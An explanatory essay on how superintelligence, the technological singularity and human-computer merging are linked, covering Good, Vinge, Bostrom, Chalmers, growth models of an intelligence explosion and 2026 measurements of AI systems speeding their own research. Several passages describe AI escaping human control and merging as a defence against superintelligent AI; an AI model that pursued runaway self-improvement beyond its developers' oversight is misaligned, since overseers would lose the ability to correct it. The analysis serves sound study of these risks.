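# Why the technological singularity and human-AI merging are linked to superintelligent AI

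## What superintelligence, the singularity and merging mean, and how they came to be linked

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest, whatever it is made of. Computers already beat the best people at chess and a growing number of other tasks, but no system beats them in virtually all domains. The technological singularity is a hypothesised turning point after which humans can no longer predict or control technological change. Merging means joining a human mind and a computer so closely that they work as one thinker.

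These three ideas developed separately. Superintelligence comes from speculation about computers in the 1960s, the singularity from a mathematician's remark in the 1950s that a science-fiction writer later took up, and merging from engineers who wanted better ways to use a computer. A person can accept any one of them and reject the others. But popular writing usually presents them together, and some of the best-known people in AI and brain implants describe merging with machines as humanity's response to superintelligent AI.

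### Superintelligence

The classic statement comes from Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine would outperform every person at every intellectual task, including designing machines. Good inferred that it could therefore design even better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He guessed that the first one would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess what its successors would contain, since other machines would design them.

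The definition that most writers now use comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) applies the term to any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. "Virtually all" allows for a few weak areas, but the larger change from Good's definition is the replacement of "machine" with "intellect". A person with a computer wired into her brain could qualify under Bostrom's definition, but hardly under Good's, unless she counted as part of the machine. The book considers brain-computer interfaces as one path to superintelligence, along with artificial intelligence, uploading (running a working copy of a particular person's brain processes on a computer), biological enhancement, and networks and organisations. It judges AI the most plausible path.

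Bostrom also distinguishes three forms a superintelligence might take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to his third chapter, adds that the outside world would seem very slow to it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist at San Diego State University, had already imagined a captive mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). One day outside would give the captive about 2,700 years to think.

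A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together. It does best on tasks that divide into parts, and it improves when it gains members or better organisation. A million copies of one competent programmer would be an example if, by dividing the work on a very large piece of software, they far outperformed every existing company. Vinge saw a faint beginning of this in USENET, the discussion network of the early internet, where system administrators solved one another's problems. He suspected that without USENET, the computer systems of 1993 would have broken down under their own complexity.

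The remaining form is quality superintelligence. *Quality superintelligence*, an entry by Pablo and Leo in an online reference work, defines it as a system at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would arrive at one human insight. The gap between a quality superintelligence and people would be roughly like the gap between people and that dog. Vinge called a mind that is only faster than a human's "weakly superhuman" and a qualitatively smarter one "strongly superhuman", and he complained that most speculation stopped at the weak kind.

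The distinction matters for merging because connecting a brain to a computer does not make its neurons faster. A merged superintelligence in which the brain still did a substantial share of the thinking would therefore have to be of the collective or quality form.

### Three senses of "singularity"

People use the word "singularity" for at least three different claims. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who worked on the idea of self-improving machines, set them out as three schools of thought. For each, he gave a modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

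| Sense | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up, and the recent past is a poor guide to how much of it to expect. | Change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so people can date future inventions with fair precision. |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future after that will differ in kind from anything before. | Only a mind at least as smart as a superhuman one could know what it would do, so the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable. |
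| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than any human can make minds smarter still, which closes a feedback loop. | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the ascent runs quickly to superintelligence. |

The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, someone might predict what computers will do in 2099 by extending Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The strong horizon claim implies that nobody can know this. The strong explosion claim implies that the curve is wrong, because progress should far outpace the old trend once chip designers think at the speed of chips.

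Moore's law is also the simplest example of accelerating change, one sense of the singularity, occurring without the others. For decades the transistor count doubled about every two years, and the industry planned its products around the next doubling. There was no horizon beyond which prediction failed, because forecasts worked well, and no intelligence explosion, because human engineers did the designing.

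The ideas can also occur separately in other ways. If a laboratory built a machine smarter than any person, but each further improvement took more effort than the last one saved, people would be unable to predict much of what the machine did, yet there would be no runaway improvement. If computing stagnated for fifty years and then a single discovery started the feedback loop, there would be an intelligence explosion without an accelerating trend before it.

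The strong horizon claim is the weakest of the set as it stands, because people can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Yudkowsky illustrated the claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, whose moves a person could predict only if they could play at its level. But a spectator who could not have predicted any of its moves could still have bet sensibly on the winner.

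Ordinary usage combines these ideas. In the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, a single definition of *Singularity* covers the radical transformation of society by technology, the moment when artificial general intelligence surpasses human intelligence, and "the transition to posthumanity". Yudkowsky found this mixing very annoying and called the result "Singularity paste". It may lead a careless reader to take evidence for the first sense, such as the falling price of computers, as evidence for the other two.

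Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* has since divided the explosion further, according to what AI must improve. A software explosion needs AI to improve only software, a second type also needs it to improve chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion needs it to improve chip production as well. None of these feedback loops involves human brains, but in 2007 Yudkowsky gave an example that did, in which a group of people with brain-computer interfaces (devices that read signals from the brain, write signals to it, or both) would use their improved minds to design the next generation of interfaces.

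### Merging and intelligence amplification

Merging is the extreme case of intelligence amplification, which means using technology to raise human intellectual performance rather than building a separate artificial mind. Pencil and paper amplify intelligence, as does a search engine, but using them isn't merging because the boundary between person and tool is clear.

The phrase goes back to W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Ashby (1956) accepted that human intellectual powers have limits, as muscles do. He pointed out that people overcame the limits of muscle by drawing on power from nature, not by breeding stronger slaves, as a Roman might have thought of doing. A modern workman has a thousand horsepower at his disposal, and Ashby wanted people to take the same approach to thinking.

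Four years later the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who later funded much of the early research on interactive computing, set out the first technical programme for merging. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) took as its model the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which depend on each other for reproduction and food. Licklider hoped that brains and computers would soon be coupled so tightly that the partnership "will think as no human brain has ever thought". This coupling did not involve surgery, but it needed computers that many users could share at once, along with better memory, programming languages and input and output equipment.

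Licklider's evidence for the benefit was a study of himself. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tracked his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs, converting other people's figures to a common measure. In one case, a few seconds of insight took several hours of calculation. A machine could do such preparation and leave the insight to him. He admitted that the sample was inadequate, but the division of labour he drew from it lasted. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and the machine would do the routine work in between.

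In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Douglas Engelbart (1962) described a system made up of a trained human and his artifacts, language and methods. Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute who later invented the computer mouse, at first rejected Ashby's term because he did not want to make people cleverer. He then accepted it on the condition that the amplified intelligence belonged to the whole system and the human's native intelligence stayed the same. To show how much depends on the tools, he tied a pencil to a brick and had people write with it. They wrote more slowly, less precisely and in larger letters. He argued that a civilisation with only brick pencils would have kept different records and might well have thought different thoughts.

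### How the ideas were joined

Licklider's paper already connects human-computer partnership with machines that outdo the brain, although readers tend to remember only the partnership. He conceded the distant future of thinking to machines alone and proposed symbiosis for the interim, with people setting the goals "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He reckoned that this left five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it. He added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500", and he expected those years to be the most creative in history.

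Engelbart described a feedback loop three years before Good published his. He planned to pursue the quickest gains first and use the increased effectiveness to pursue the next ones. He therefore proposed starting with tools for computer programmers, who could use them to build better programming tools. This loop has the same structure as an intelligence explosion, but it is much slower and depends on people. In Good's argument, people only have to build the first ultraintelligent machine, and machines design the later ones.

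In a 1958 tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vernor Vinge gave the word "singularity" its present meaning. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he said he first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The dictionary's earliest citation is his short piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, which compared the creation of intelligences greater than our own to the centre of a black hole, which no one can see into. He was partly describing a problem for writers, who found that a realistic story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

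Vinge thought von Neumann was still talking about normal progress, only very fast, whereas he himself saw the arrival of something smarter than human as the essence of the singularity. His 1993 essay, which he gave as a talk at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, includes all three senses of the term within a few paragraphs. It opens with the acceleration of progress, moves to "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and only then reaches the point where existing models of the world fail. Yudkowsky's classification of Vinge under the event horizon is therefore a little too simple.

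The same essay is where merging enters the argument. Vinge named four ways in which science might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as one superhuman entity;
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that one may reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent;
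- biological improvements to the natural human intellect.

Vinge saw having several routes as a reason for confidence, because if one failed, another might succeed. But he also wrote that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and he added in a later reprint that the biological one does too, indirectly, so a long stall in hardware would slow all four. Based on the hardware trend, he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

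He devoted much of the essay to intelligence amplification, which he thought was very likely an easier route than pure AI. He argued that evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans, so building on what we have should be simpler than working out what we are and then building a machine that reproduces all of it. He wrote that even in 1993, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. His suggested projects included chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers, software to help groups think together and, most speculatively, direct connections to the brain.

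Vinge was more cautious about those connections than many who came after him. He thought a link of only 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke patients, and that the electrodes might not have to hit precisely chosen neurons because people learn flexibly. But he called adding a fast channel to the brain's existing senses "vastly more intractable". He said that simply placing a grid of receivers in an adult brain would not work, and suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the hardware.

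Vinge had also hoped that this approach would be safer, since people would take part in the change instead of watching it, but he had given up that hope by the end of the essay. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness, and that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one that had grown from "fang and talon". He still considered humans becoming their own successors to be among the best outcomes imaginable.

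Vinge also described merging as a feature of the world after the singularity. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at far higher rates than speech or writing allow. When pieces of a self can be copied and joined, and a self can grow or shrink to fit the problem, the boundary between minds loses much of its meaning. He called this an essential feature of the singularity.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and the best-known advocate of the singularity, made that feature central. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he presented the singularity as the culmination of a merger between biological thinking and technology, and dated it to 2045. Vinge had treated machines and amplified humans as alternative routes to the same upheaval, but Kurzweil described a single process in which people add computing power to themselves until most of their thinking is nonbiological. On his account,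 the superintelligence is us, not an alien intellect. The sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), is subtitled *When We Merge with AI*. Kurzweil reaches his conclusions by extending exponential trends, which is why Yudkowsky lists him under accelerating change. He also describes life after the singularity in some detail, which the strong horizon claim rules out.

In the following decade the idea moved from books to companies. Elon Musk co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016 and has described its long-term aim as a symbiosis with AI that would let people keep up with it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in a 2017 essay called *The Merge* that merging is probably humanity's best-case scenario. Both men assume that superintelligent AI will arrive independently of merging, so merging became a response to it. The hope that Vinge had raised and dropped in 1993 became the main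 argument for merging.

### Three separate claims

This history leaves three links between merging and superintelligent AI, and they need different things to be true.

One link is that merging is a route to superintelligence. If joining brains to computers raised human performance far enough, the result would meet Bostrom's definition. For that, the connection has to carry enough information to matter, and the brain has to contribute something that the computer lacks. Otherwise, the computer alone would be the superintelligence. Merging also has to get there before AI alone does. If it doesn't, merging may still happen, but it will not be how superintelligence arrived.

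Another view is that merging is part of the singularity itself. Kurzweil's version is almost true by definition. If "singularity" is the name for the merger, the two must go together, but this doesn't show whether the merger will happen. Vinge makes the stronger claim that the borders between minds will dissolve once superhuman minds exist. That would not necessarily include human minds, because machines could share thoughts at high speed with one another and leave people out.

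The last is that merging is a defence against superintelligent AI. This assumes that such AI is coming, that merged people could match it or at least keep some control over it, and that they would still want what people want.

Whether merging could protect people from superintelligent AI depends on whether joining a brain to a computer can produce superintelligence. If it can't, the AI would outclass merged people much as it outclasses everyone else. If it can, the defence consists of turning human beings, with human motives, into superintelligences, and Vinge's worry about "fang and talon" fully applies to them.

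## How superintelligence is supposed to bring about the singularity

The main argument that superintelligence would bring about a singularity rests on a feedback loop, in which machines that are better than people at designing machines would design even better ones. For most of the sixty years since I. J. Good published the argument, nobody had data to test it. Such data now exists because AI systems do part of the work of building their successors, and economists have begun to estimate how strong the loop is.

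### Good's argument

Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would lead to an intelligence explosion, but he skipped the steps in between. The philosopher David Chalmers spelled them out in *The Singularity* (2010). If the first such machine is a better designer than people are, it can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, the new one must be more intelligent than the first. The new machine is also a better designer than the machine that designed it, so by the same reasoning it can design one more intelligent than itself, and so on.

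Good's reasoning shows that each machine can design a better one, but not how much better, so his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong. Suppose the second machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the first, the third is 5 per cent more intelligent than the second, and the gain keeps halving. The sequence never ends, and each machine is more intelligent than its designer, but none is more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first.

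Comparing a machine with individual people leaves another gap, because thousands of researchers build today's AI systems together, and a machine could outdo each of them without outdoing all of them. The usual reply is that software can be copied. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make this reply in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper estimates that once AI systems can do expert-level AI research at running costs like today's, a single leading company will have enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. On this view, the explosion could begin with machines no cleverer than a good researcher, provided there are enough of them.

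### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with separate premises, so that a critic has to say which one is false. He distinguished AI at least as intelligent as an average human, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human (he called this "AI+"), and superintelligence ("AI++"), which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

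1. Before long, there will be human-level AI.
2. If there is human-level AI, then soon after there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, then soon after there will be superintelligence.

Chalmers concluded that there will be superintelligence before too long. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, although he thought years would not be unreasonable for the later steps.

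Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a ban on the research, and a general loss of interest in it. The condition does not cover everything that might prevent superintelligence, since that would make the argument trivial. If machines could not make much better machines, for example, that would make the third premise false rather than count as a defeater.

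Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate any machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and a simulated brain that behaved like a person would be human-level AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He measured intelligence only by behaviour, which let him set aside the objection that a simulated mind would lack real understanding. A system that produced superintelligent plans would transform the world whether or not it understood them. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

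The second premise depends on people building human-level AI by what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Brain simulation has the same problem, because even a perfect simulation is only as intelligent as the original brain. It could still help indirectly, for instance if simulated researchers on fast hardware found an extendible method.

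Chalmers expected machine learning, in which a system improves by training on examples or experience, to be extendible, because people could improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. So far he has been right. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), an economic model of the feedback loop, uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. A doubling of the computing power used in training has gone with a rise of about 4.5 points, and the relationship has stayed close to a straight line across many orders of magnitude.

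That record doesn't guarantee the method will work past human level. AI systems have learned much of what they know from text people wrote, and Chan and colleagues point out that people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for a system that is better than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers have avoided this problem by letting the system make its own attempts and learn from which ones succeed. It is much less clear how to do this when nobody can check an answer quickly.

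Chalmers also considered enhanced brains, which he counted as AI if they included non-biological parts. They could start the same loop, as in Yudkowsky's example of people with brain-computer interfaces. But Chalmers suspected that this would be "at best a first stage", because biological processing is slow and the brain's architecture may impose limits too. He thought that at some point either the biological core would be removed or wholly new systems would overtake the enhanced brains.

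The third premise depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, under which an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can design one that is 10 per cent more intelligent again, the gains compound. Chalmers thought the true return might be higher, since the modest gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seemed enough to explain why Turing invented the computer and the average person invents nothing of importance. The thesis doesn't need to hold for ever, because gains of 10 per cent a step raise intelligence a hundredfold in 49 steps. If it fails, the gains can shrink at each step, as in the series 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent. Chalmers regarded such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument.

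### A simple growth model

A short equation shows how much depends on the proportionality thesis:

dI/dt = k · I^p

Here I is the level of intelligence, dI/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k sets the starting speed. The exponent p measures how strongly intelligence feeds back into its own improvement. Doubling intelligence multiplies the rate of improvement by about 1.4 if p is 0.5, by 2 if p is 1, and by about 2.8 if p is 1.5. If p is 0, more intelligence doesn't speed up research, and intelligence rises at a constant rate.

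Start with I = 1 and k = 0.5 a year, so that intelligence is at first rising by half its initial level each year. The three exponents then give these results:

| Exponent p | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Level after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 3.3 years | 4 |
| 1 | 1.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.4 years | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years | no finite value |

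The curves look alike at first. After one year the levels are about 1.6, 1.6 and 1.8, a difference that a noisy measurement could easily miss. But with p = 1.5, each doubling takes only about 71 per cent as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into exactly four years. The level is 16 after three years and 100 after 3.6, and it grows without limit as year 4 approaches, a point mathematicians call a singularity.

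Economists get the exponent p from a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows how AI changes p. In Jones's model, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work, and new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up. λ measures the first effect (1 would mean no duplication) and β measures the second (0 would mean that ideas never get harder to find). With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress slows relative to the level already reached. If AI does the research, each gain in software efficiency lets the same computers run more AI researchers, and p becomes 1 + λ − β. For instance, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, automation would raise p from 0.5 to 1.2.

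In this model, AI software becomes more efficient but not more intelligent. Ord describes the result as a labour explosion, in which the same computers do more and more work of roughly the same quality. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

### Why the curve would not reach infinity

Nobody working on these models seems to expect any real quantity to become infinite. Energy, matter and computing power are finite, and Ord lists several limits that an intelligence explosion might reach before it came near the limits of physics. Silicon chips and neural networks can improve only so much. A system may lack training data on subjects that nobody has written about. Even an ideal reasoner would need experiments to learn some things and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Growth that starts out explosive could therefore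 level off well below any level of ability that people imagine for superintelligence.

Ord's main criticism of the simple equation is that it treats feedback as continuous, when in reality an improvement has to go round the loop before it can help produce the next one. He compares this to a microphone placed 30 metres from its loudspeaker, where the sound would get louder in steps about a tenth of a second long. In AI, a step takes months if it involves training a model, or years if it involves developing a new generation of chip-making equipment. He calls the length of a step the generation time.

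If generation time has any lower limit, a vertical curve is impossible, because only finitely many generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. A curve can reach infinity only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three, and they reach infinite speed after four years. Every step multiplies speed by the same factor, so all the acceleration comes from the shrinking time between doublings, and it ends once some part of the process, such as building a factory, cannot be made any faster.

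Ord therefore thinks that in the most likely form of explosive growth, the growth rate rises for a while but the curve never becomes vertical. As AI takes over more of the research, generation times fall from human speeds towards machine speeds, and growth accelerates. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth continues at a faster exponential rate, then levels off as it nears some ceiling. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop with similar elements: a gain from better AI research tools, a delay before that gain speeds up research, and a "frontier hardness" that makes each further improvement more difficult.

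This removes the most dramatic version of the singularity, but the reason for concern remains. Ord notes that if AI only made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, the world would still go through a decade of AI progress every year.

### Objections to the premises

The philosopher David Thorstad's main objection in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* is to the growth assumptions behind the third premise. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, and that a process that depends on many inputs moves at the pace of the scarcest one. Evidence from outside AI strongly supports the first point. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, all of which have needed ever more research effort to sustain steady progress. Chip-makers, for example, had to keep hiring more researchers to keep up Moore's law for decades.

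In an intelligence explosion, research effort would also grow, because each advance would add to the AI workforce. The outcome depends on whether the workforce or the difficulty of research grows faster. Researchers measure this by dividing the growth in software efficiency by the growth in the research effort that produced it. After full automation, progress would speed up if this ratio was above 1 and fade if it was below. Chan and colleagues call the ratio r. It is not the exponent p, but in Jones's model it equals λ/β, so r and p cross 1 together.

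Chan and colleagues report central estimates of this ratio between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill derived from historical data. If the ratio stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The general record of diminishing returns therefore doesn't rule out an explosion. But estimates from three subfields are weak evidence for such a large claim, and all come from a period when people did the research.

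The bottleneck objection is harder to answer, because AI researchers need to run experiments to find better algorithms, and experiments take computing power. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing the computers that a thousand people used before might spend most of their time waiting for them. Chan and colleagues accept that an explosion driven by software alone looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody yet knows whether they have to. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at full scale, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small ones, and better research might improve the extrapolation.

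Past progress may also have depended on computing power more than it seems. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that improvements in algorithms have been much larger for big models than for small ones. If better algorithms help only on bigger machines, a large improvement in algorithms would have to wait until someone built those machines.

Data and training time could also limit the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. Ord's generation time could be three months or more, because training runs can take that long, although developers can shorten it by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

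AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI eliminates the computing power needed for one of them. Training then takes half as much computing power, with no further gain until somebody improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They think AI will very likely help more with some parts of model training than with others, and that this would produce spurts. An outside observer would find it hard to tell a spurt from the beginning of an explosion.

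A different kind of objection is that intelligence isn't a single quantity, so the I in the equation doesn't stand for anything. When Chalmers gave his argument as a talk, Massimo Pigliucci complained on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers had refused to define AI at any of its three levels. The published paper defines them, but in terms of more and less intelligence, so Chalmers restated the argument without the word "intelligence". This version assumes that some ability, perhaps programming, helps a system create other systems with more of that ability. It also assumes that increasing this ability increases others, such as the ability to do science. The first ability would then grow explosively, and the others would grow with it.

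This reply saves the argument but adds an assumption, that different abilities improve together. Programming skill, for example, might grow enormously while political judgement hardly improved. Chalmers called the extent to which abilities rise together "a substantive open question". Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" abilities, which help to improve AI, from "broad" ones, which affect the rest of the economy, and they think a near-term acceleration is more likely in the narrow kind. It would show up in software, mathematics and games, where a computer can check results quickly, whereas a superintelligence has to outperform people in virtually all domains.

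Whether AI progress is exponential can also depend on which reasonable scale is used to measure it. Chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line on the Elo scale, the usual rating system. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a given opponent, and on that measure they have improved exponentially. Ord shows that taking a logarithm can change whether progress seems to be speeding up or slowing down, but does not affect whether a curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

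In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) doubts that the self-improvement loop can run without people. He accepts that AI systems already improve parts of themselves. AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go, the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software, and AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train its underlying language model. But in each case people set the goals and built the framework. Klainerman compares this to research on the origin of life, where chemists can make many of a cell's components but cannot get them to sustain one another. He also asks what score a system could have optimised to get from Newton's mechanics to general relativity.

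He rightly distinguishes improving components from sustaining a whole process, and no public demonstration has shown AI sustaining the whole process. This weakens the case for a fully autonomous explosion more than the case for acceleration in general. A research group in which people supply a few central ideas and AI does everything else could still move many times faster than today's groups. AI has also improved a great deal over the past decade through larger computers, better data and many small refinements. It is unknown whether that kind of progress can lead to superintelligence without another conceptual leap.

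Chalmers thought that a lack of will was the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion, because either people or the machines might decide against it. Some resistance is already visible, although it mostly targets local projects. Cunningham and colleagues report that residents' opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

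### The claims of 2026

In 2026, several prominent people said the singularity had begun, and Kahn (2026) collected their statements in *Welcome to the singularity* for *Fortune*. Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity", and Sam Altman agreed in July. In August, Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, wrote to their investors that the world had entered it on 1 January. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had started that year. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, was more cautious, placing humanity in the "foothills".

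Musk and Altman had said much the same before. Klainerman quotes Musk as saying in February 2025 that humanity was "on the event horizon of the singularity", and Altman as saying in June that humanity was already past the event horizon and that "the takeoff has started". Neither statement included a measurement that could have shown it to be wrong.

Kahn reports that the number of companies incorporating through Stripe more than doubled from January, that new sign-ups rose by 50 per cent in a year, and that the typical new business was earning 50 per cent more than the previous year's newcomers had at the same stage. An analysis of American census data found 20 per cent more one-person firms since 2025 and hardly any change in the number of larger ones, which fits the idea that AI agents let one person do the work of several. These figures are evidence that AI is changing business quickly,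 but not that AI is improving itself. Stripe would have seen similar numbers if AI progress had stopped in January and people had spent the year learning to use the AI they already had.

According to Kahn, Clark defined the singularity differently, as the moment when AI speeds up science to a pace that people struggle to keep up with. Mathematics may have come close to that in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, addressing more than 370 open problems. Mathematicians expect to need months or years to work through them. Yet Clark also co-wrote the September paper in which Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains from automating AI research "have not yet reached the threshold" for an intelligence explosion. The two statements are compatible because Clark's "the singularity has begun" is a claim about the pace of science, not about Good's feedback loop.

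### Measuring the feedback loop

The most direct evidence about the loop comes from inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showing that AI wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

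The second figure rose very quickly, but it is Anthropic's own estimate, based on ratings by its own models. It also measures AI's share of the work rather than the speed of the work. If AI did 26 per cent of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would go only about a third faster. Anthropic has looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress and has not found one.

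Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how strong the loop would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computers. A one-point gain on the Epoch index takes about 15 per cent more efficiency in the algorithms. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year recently, so the researchers assume that 15 per cent more efficiency takes 15 per cent more effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would cross the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

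They then estimated how much each point had actually raised productivity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies could not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey that Anthropic published between the two releases, its staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well below the threshold of 15 per cent. Meeting that threshold at every point would have required about a ninefold gain.

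Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Research also depends on computing power for experiments, so a gain in engineers' productivity overstates the gain to research as a whole. On the other hand, 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the tools improved greatly, and the value of the latest point may be higher than that of the first. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models grew a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that it now finds them much more useful.

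The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate because it assumes that efficiency grows exactly in step with research effort, a ratio of 1. If the ratios of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues cite measure the same thing, the threshold falls to between 8 and 13 per cent, a range that includes the 9 per cent estimate. The available data therefore point towards a loop that is not yet self-sustaining, but they cannot confidently rule out a self-sustaining one. Ord gives a reason to expect this uncertainty to continue. Near the borderline, tiny differences in the strength of the feedback lead to completely different futures, and no measure of AI capability is precise enough to detect them. A measurement over a few months also cannot show how the feedback will behave later, when different bottlenecks may apply.

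Forecasters mostly put the explosion in the future too. In August 2025 a group of experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple in speed by 2029. A group of people with strong forecasting records gave a median of 8 per cent. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, which expects faster progress than most. According to the update's title, the intelligence explosion looks set to happen "in 2027 After All". Even that forecast implies that the explosion had not started when Musk, Altman and the Collisons said the singularity had begun.

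### Whether a singularity needs superintelligence

In the version of the argument that most researchers now use, an intelligence explosion would produce superintelligence, which reverses the order that the popular account suggests. Good started with a machine that already surpassed everyone, but the loop that Chan and colleagues describe could start with large numbers of expert-level AI researchers. Chalmers had pointed out that even a system well below human level could in principle be enough, if it could improve itself.

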